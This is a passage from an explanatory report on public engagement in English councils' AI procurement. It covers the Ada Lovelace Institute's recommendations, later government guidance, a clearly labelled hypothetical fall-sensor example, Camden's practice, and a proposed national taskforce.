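His case is strongest on technical claims, which few councils can test alone. It is weaker on public engagement, because his recommendations give residents no role in licensing. A national authority could establish that a fall sensor is accurate and secure, but it would not know whether older people in a particular town want one in their bedrooms. Councils would still need to ask them, though licensing would spare councils from judging the engineering too.

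### What has changed since 2024

The institute finished its research before the July 2024 election, and the documents it reviewed date from the previous Conservative government. It expected the Procurement Act 2023 to take effect that October, but the Act applies to procurements that began on or after 24 February 2025. The Act requires public bodies to publish notices about their purchases. This should help residents find out what a council is buying, but it doesn't give them a say in the purchase. In its 2025 note on social value, the UK Government suggests that service users and communities "could be consulted" and refers buyers to the Act's sections on preliminary market engagement.

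Newer guidance is firmer about involving people. In its playbook, the UK Government says public bodies "must" understand people's needs through user research and by engaging with the public "as appropriate", both when they define an AI system and when they deploy it. The playbook mentions underrepresented people and those most likely to experience harm. But its chapter on buying AI, which covers business cases, routes to market and contract requirements, has no step for consulting the public.

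The *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, which in December 2025 replaced the Data Ethics Framework the institute had reviewed, goes further. It describes proactive public engagement as "critical" to understanding a system's effects on society, and suggests bringing project teams and affected people together to discuss what could go wrong. Before signing a contract, buyers should consider asking suppliers how they engaged with users and affected communities during development. Suppliers may have done this in another country, so their answers can't replace talking to local residents. Both documents also leave public bodies to judge when engagement is appropriate, which the institute wanted guidance to settle. The Government Digital Service's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025) announced plans for an updated version in the first half of 2026.

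Councils in England also have their own guide, the LGA's *Responsibly buying AI*. UKAuthority's *LOTI and LGA launch guide for responsible AI in local government* (2025) reported that the LGA and the London Office of Technology and Innovation launched it in April 2025 after developing it with the equality and data protection regulators. It has questions for each role in commissioning and procurement, to help councils comply with the equality duty and data protection law. This addresses one of the institute's main complaints, that councils had to work out for themselves how general duties applied to buying AI.

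But the UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement*, from 2020, are still online, and the playbook refers buyers to them. The page for the UK Government's *Understanding artificial intelligence* also still tells public sector organisations to follow them. In *Did you use AI to write this tender?*, Sanchez-Graells criticised an earlier procurement note for collecting various guidance without elaborating on any of it. Councils now have better advice on engagement than in 2024, but also more documents to reconcile.

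Progress on the institute's other proposals is mixed. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish details of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions. As of December 2025, the government only recommended that councils do the same. The institute wanted the Crown Commercial Service to pilot impact assessments, and that service became part of the Government Commercial Agency (2026) in April 2026.

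More guidance may follow. Lepper reported in *Watchdog to publish AI procurement guidance for councils* that the Information Commissioner's Office was planning advice for public bodies on buying AI. In April 2026, the ministry responsible for local government held drop-in sessions on AI ethics with councils across England to find out what helps or hinders responsible use. The ministry is using what it heard to plan its next phase of support, according to MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery* (2026).

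## How a council can involve residents when it buys AI

### What buyers told the institute

*Spending wisely*, by Machirori and Studman, has about two pages on engagement, with some advice councils can use while they wait for clearer guidance. Most of the paper is about why councils in England find it so hard to buy AI well. The institute interviewed 29 experts from 19 organisations, including AI suppliers, regulators, academics, charities and people who had worked in local and central government. It then held a workshop for 17 people under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. This probably made the discussion franker, but readers can't tell whether a complaint came from one council or many.

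The institute chose these people for their professional experience and did not consult residents for the study, so its advice on engagement is based on what professionals think would work. Some of the buyers and academics said that procurement discussions also frequently exclude the communities affected.

The interviews help explain why buyers struggle to judge suppliers' claims. Suppliers often cite intellectual property when they refuse to show how a model works or what data they trained it on. Many buyers lack the skills to interpret the technical material in a bid or to know what else to request. Councils seldom share their results, which interviewees said some vendors exploit by exaggerating how widely and how well their products work. The company selling a system may not have developed it. Once the system is running, councils often rely on the supplier to evaluate it.

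### From a question to a contract

Machirori and Studman advise councils to start by asking which questions the public could help them answer. Those questions should determine when to involve people and how much power to give them, from informing them to making the decision with them.

Suppose a council is considering fall sensors, which warn it when someone becomes unsteady, and the supplier forecasts that they will cut falls by 30%. The council, the supplier and the figures in this example are made up.

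The council should first ask whether it needs sensors at all. It can ask this openly only during commissioning, before anyone has decided to buy them. Residents might say that they fall on badly lit stairs, or that they have waited months for a handrail. The council could learn this from a few visits to lunch clubs, and consultation would be enough as long as it was willing to drop the idea of sensors.

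If sensors still look useful, the council could invite a small group of older residents, relatives and carers to negotiate the conditions on which they would accept them. It could do this before it writes the tender, the document that tells suppliers what to offer. The group might accept sensors in the hall but not the bedroom. Some members might want a switch to turn them off when visitors come, while relatives might prefer no switch. The council would have to settle that disagreement, and it should give priority to the people who will live with the sensors.

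Machirori and Studman suggest treating residents and frontline staff as subject specialists who can inform a system's design and how the council uses it. Residents bring lived experience, and staff know the existing systems. In the example, a home carer might point out that the local physiotherapist has an eight-week waiting list, so a warning that someone is likely to fall this week would achieve little. An engineer testing the sensors would have no reason to notice this.

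The public can also influence decisions about data. Interviewees warned that councils that give data to suppliers do not always get it back, and may have to pay for what the supplier learns from it. Fall sensors would record when people get up, go to bed and use the bathroom. Residents might want the contract to stop the supplier from selling that record and the council from using it to reduce someone's care. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper about AI in public spaces, recommends similar contract terms, including banned uses, regular reviews and conditions for shutting a system down.

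### Comparing promises with results

Machirori and Studman want councils to compare the benefits and harms they expected from a system with what happened once it was in use. They recommend engaging communities at this stage too, because a council can't always see the effects itself.

In the example, the council installs sensors in 200 homes and compares those homes with 200 similar ones on the waiting list. Before signing the contract, it agrees with the residents' group to review the scheme if more than 20 people say the sensors make them feel watched. The made-up results after a year are as follows.

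| Measure | Year before | Supplier's forecast | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in the 200 homes with sensors | 120 | 84 | 102 |
| Falls in the 200 homes without sensors | 120 | None | 110 |
| People with sensors who felt watched | Not applicable | None | 50 |
| People who had unplugged their sensor | Not applicable | None | 30 |

The supplier could truthfully advertise a 15% drop in falls, but falls also dropped by about 8% in homes without sensors, perhaps because the winter was mild. The remaining difference of eight falls between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The council would also need to count falls from ambulance or care records, because unplugged sensors would miss falls and make the scheme look more successful than it was.

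The number of people who felt watched, 50, is well over the agreed limit, so the council has to review the scheme. It might move the sensors, offer them only to people who ask, or end the contract. Deciding how many prevented falls would justify making 50 people uncomfortable at home is a value judgement that the figures can't settle, and older residents are at least as qualified to make it as the council. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for the council to explain away a bad result after spending the money.

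Some residents may hesitate to complain to the council that provides their care. Machirori and Studman suggest that where councils can't engage people directly, voluntary and community organisations could help collect the information. In this case a local charity for older people might get more honest answers than the council would.

### Social witnesses

Machirori and Studman also point to "social witnesses" in some Latin American countries. They describe these as individuals or groups from a community who monitor the whole procurement process and hold officials to account for their decisions and for whether the service delivers what the supplier promised. They cite Hivos' *Citizen participation and public procurement in Latin America* (2021), whose case studies include Mexico's scheme.

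Mexico's witnesses are closer to professional monitors than this description suggests. According to Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, an independent committee accredits them, sets their fees and can remove those who perform badly. Witnesses can't choose which projects to monitor. The Basel Institute on Governance, which also works against corruption, says in its *Integrity Pact case study in Mexico* that they apply through a public tender and that the procurement authority pays them. It thinks paying them in a professional and open way has contributed to the scheme's success.

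At the end of a tender, the witness must report in writing on whether the tender complied with the law. According to the Basel Institute on Governance, witnesses have monitored hundreds of tenders since 2004, but there were only 25 registered witnesses in 2016 (19 individuals and six civil society organisations).

A British council could borrow the idea to show that it bought honestly. A witness to the fall-sensor purchase could check that officials scored every bid by the published criteria and did not favour a supplier they already knew. But a council can follow the law and still buy a sensor that residents don't want in their bedrooms. The witness also reports at the end of the tender, before anyone has lived with the product. The council would still need to talk to the people who will use the sensors, and to talk to them again once they have lived with them.

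### What Camden has done

The London borough of Camden has tried some of these ideas in planning how to buy homecare, the support that helps people live at home. According to Freeguard's *How can public bodies engage with the public during tech procurement?*, the council's Mission Incubator recommended involving residents throughout, including in setting the strategy, scoring bids and evaluating suppliers' performance. It also wanted residents to help define what social value means locally. The plans were for a care service, not an AI system, and Freeguard does not report whether residents went on to score any bids.

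Scoring bids may give residents less power than it seems to. If the fall-sensor group scored bids on privacy and comfort, and those scores made up 10% of the total marks, a bid that got zero from the group could still win on price. A minimum pass mark for privacy would prevent this.

Camden has involved residents more directly in its general rules on data. Camden Council's *Camden updates Data Charter* (2023) describes a panel of around 20 residents who met for three day-long sessions in early 2023 to revise principles that an earlier panel had helped write. The participation charity Involve ran the sessions, with support from experts at the Alan Turing Institute. Residents discussed case studies of data and AI so they had something concrete to make recommendations about.

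Camden Council now applies the charter to generative AI, which produces text and other content. *Camden's Generative AI Pilot Programme* describes six-month test cycles with roughly 100 to 200 participants each, and lists 75 uses that the council is exploring. The council puts every new tool or use through a data protection assessment and its own AI risk assessment, and publishes assessments for residents to read. It also tracks productivity, quality and innovation against cost. Residents' views of the results aren't on that list, although one of the uses is finding themes in residents' responses to public consultations.

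Camden's residents helped to write the principles, while staff decide how to apply them to each tool. This is efficient because one charter can cover dozens of purchases. But the second panel met in early 2023 and can't have seen how the council would use most of the tools it is now testing. A principle such as using data for the public good is too general to settle whether the council should put a sensor in someone's bedroom.

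### The 2025 principles

Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, has launched a set of principles for involving the public when governments buy AI. It launched them with ParticipationAI, a team based in Spain, on 6 October 2025, at an event alongside an international summit on open government. *Principles for Public Participation in AI Procurement* presents the project as a response both to the large sums governments spend on AI and to the new AI features in tools they already use.

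The first draft drew on ICTlogy's *Meaningful Stakeholder Engagement in Public Procurement for Artificial Intelligence*, a playbook that ParticipationAI commissioned from Ismael Peña-López. After reviewing the literature and interviewing 10 experts, Peña-López concluded that engagement is often improvised, generic or limited to consultation with no real influence. In *Washington Workshop* (2025), Tim Davies of Connected by Data describes how the partners then drafted the principles openly online and tested them with governments, procurement experts and people who run participation exercises.

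The principles cover involving affected communities at every stage of buying and managing AI. In *Making the case for public participation in AI procurement*, Davies adds two needs that Machirori and Studman do not discuss in their advice on engagement. People need help learning enough to take part, and they need independent expert advice. Without that advice, the fall-sensor group might learn most of what it knows about sensors from the company selling them.

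Davies also argues that the early stages matter because AI systems can be hard to change later. When a social work team keeps its own case notes, clients, staff and managers can agree to change how they work. If AI manages the notes, the change may have to go through the supplier's contract. Davies compares such systems to roads, where authorities usually consult people because a road is hard to move once built. The comparison is weaker for a small tool on a one-year contract. Davies accepts that engagement should be proportionate and could become more routine as people understand the technology better.

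The Open Contracting Partnership, which helped the campaigners launch the principles, takes a slightly different view of when to involve the public. In *Who to involve*, it advises buyers that public participation is especially important when AI directly affects services to residents. A council that took this too literally might consult people about fall sensors but not about software that summarises their case notes, repeating the "back office" mistake.

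*Spending wisely*, Camden's practice and the principles support one another less than they might appear to, because they are not fully independent. Machirori and Studman thank Davies and two members of Camden's staff for taking part in their research, and Freeguard wrote the Camden case study for Connected by Data. The principles also needed testing in practice. Just after the launch, Davies was planning to seek funding to help governments try them and to produce case studies (*Weeknotes*, Davies 2025).

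### Whether councils can afford it

People interviewed for *Spending wisely* liked the idea of a central way for communities to report how AI affects them, but worried that it would burden councils that are already stretched. Most kinds of engagement raise the same worry, because councils have to pay for staff time, rooms and travel, and ideally for participants' time too. Delay can also be harmful because, if fall sensors work, some people will fall without them while the council is still discussing whether to buy them.

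Machirori and Studman reply that there is no single way to engage the public and that councils can choose where it would be most useful. Voluntary groups can also represent communities where direct engagement isn't possible. This saves the council effort but moves much of the work to charities that may be just as short of money, so the council should expect to pay them. Groups also know their own members best, and an older person who never leaves the house may not belong to one, though this may be just the person the council wants to give a sensor.

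Small exercises can still be useful. Davies and colleagues helped the housing association Peabody ask residents about its data strategy. According to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26*, they used an existing residents' panel and drop-in sessions as well as focus groups, which must have saved some of the cost of finding people. They spoke to tens of people, while Peabody manages over 100,000 homes, but Davies thought even this produced powerful insights. That is the organisers' own judgement of their work, but *Access denied?* also found specific faults by interviewing only 26 people.

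A council can also make public engagement part of the contract. *The urban right to AI* proposes that buyers specify how to recruit participants, how to run the sessions and what to pay people. Suppliers would then have to include the work in their price, so a bidder that skipped it would no longer look cheaper. But the council still pays for the work, and a supplier has little reason to look hard for people who dislike its product. The council could avoid that conflict of interest by choosing an independent organisation to run the sessions. It would also have to hold the first discussions itself, because there is no supplier yet when it is deciding whether to buy anything.

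Freeguard adds that some of the spending produces guidance and knowledge a council can reuse. People in Camden also think participation makes policies more legitimate and stable, though Freeguard gives no figures to compare with the cost.

If the made-up council's contract costs £120,000 and talking to residents costs £6,000, engagement adds 5%. It pays for itself if it raises the chance of avoiding a completely wasted contract by five percentage points, even before counting any harm to residents. The same sessions would cost more than a £5,000 piece of software, so the objection is strong for small purchases but weak for expensive systems that people will have in their homes. Councils buying similar products could also share what they learn, although residents in one town can't give permission on behalf of those in another.

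Unwillingness among residents seems less of an obstacle. ai@cam concluded from its interim results that residents were willing partners in developing AI for councils, provided it met their needs and they had a part in developing it.

### The proposed taskforce

Some problems are too big for one council to solve, however well it consults residents. Machirori and Studman originally had separate recommendations for different government bodies, but the people they tested these on persuaded them that the work needed to be coordinated. They proposed a National Taskforce for Procurement of AI in Local Government, owned jointly by central and local government, that would run for at least three years.

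It would start with four actions:

- making laws and guidance clear, consistent and practical
- gathering evidence about the AI councils use and deciding how to measure success
- writing contract templates and assessment frameworks that strengthen councils' bargaining position
- designing training so that buyers can question suppliers' claims

The second action includes a way for the public to report how AI in their communities affects them. In the fall-sensor example, reports from several towns might show that people in all of them were unplugging the same product. A single council would see only its own 30 cases and might blame its installers.

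Residents would have no guaranteed seats on the taskforce. Machirori and Studman list the expertise it needs, such as data governance, engineering and contract management, and the departments and regulators that should contribute. The list includes public engagement, but as a professional skill. They also say the taskforce must be in constant discussion with suppliers, while residents could send in reports. That is a strange arrangement for a body meant to make AI work for the public. Reserving a few paid places for residents would be a simple improvement, and those members could press the taskforce to act on the reports.

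In the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release of 14 November 2024, *UK Government should establish a national taskforce*, Imogen Parker said procurement was "holding local government back" from using AI to deliver real benefits. The government does not appear to have replied publicly to the proposal or set up the taskforce. After a June 2025 workshop on involving citizens, a group led by the LGA outlined a smaller, local project on AI governance and asked DSIT to fund it, but the campaign group Connected by Data reports that it is not currently moving forward. Connected by Data is also starting to plan for its own closure, so councils may soon have less help with participation.

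MHCLG Digital, part of the housing and local government ministry, heard from 60 councils in its April 2026 sessions. Their complaints were much like those in *Spending wisely* 17 months earlier. Councils said that they had no clear minimum standards, that guidance was confusing and too abstract, and that staff lacked the skills to buy and manage AI. They also said that people often reduce ethics to data protection and legal duties.

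The ministry is now exploring minimum standards, shared learning between councils, and training, including for councillors. It is also funding the LGA to help produce an AI playbook for local government, build a larger network for councils to learn from one another, and create a standard template that combines data protection, equality and other assessments. This work covers parts of the taskforce's first, third and fourth actions. The ministry has not announced contract templates or a way for the public to report problems.

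It describes its sessions as "co-design", but council staff do the designing, and its plans give residents no role. It scheduled further workshops for August and September 2026 to find out whether all councils could share a baseline for responsible AI, which would inform a template for their AI policies. The baseline could set out when a council should talk to residents before buying AI.
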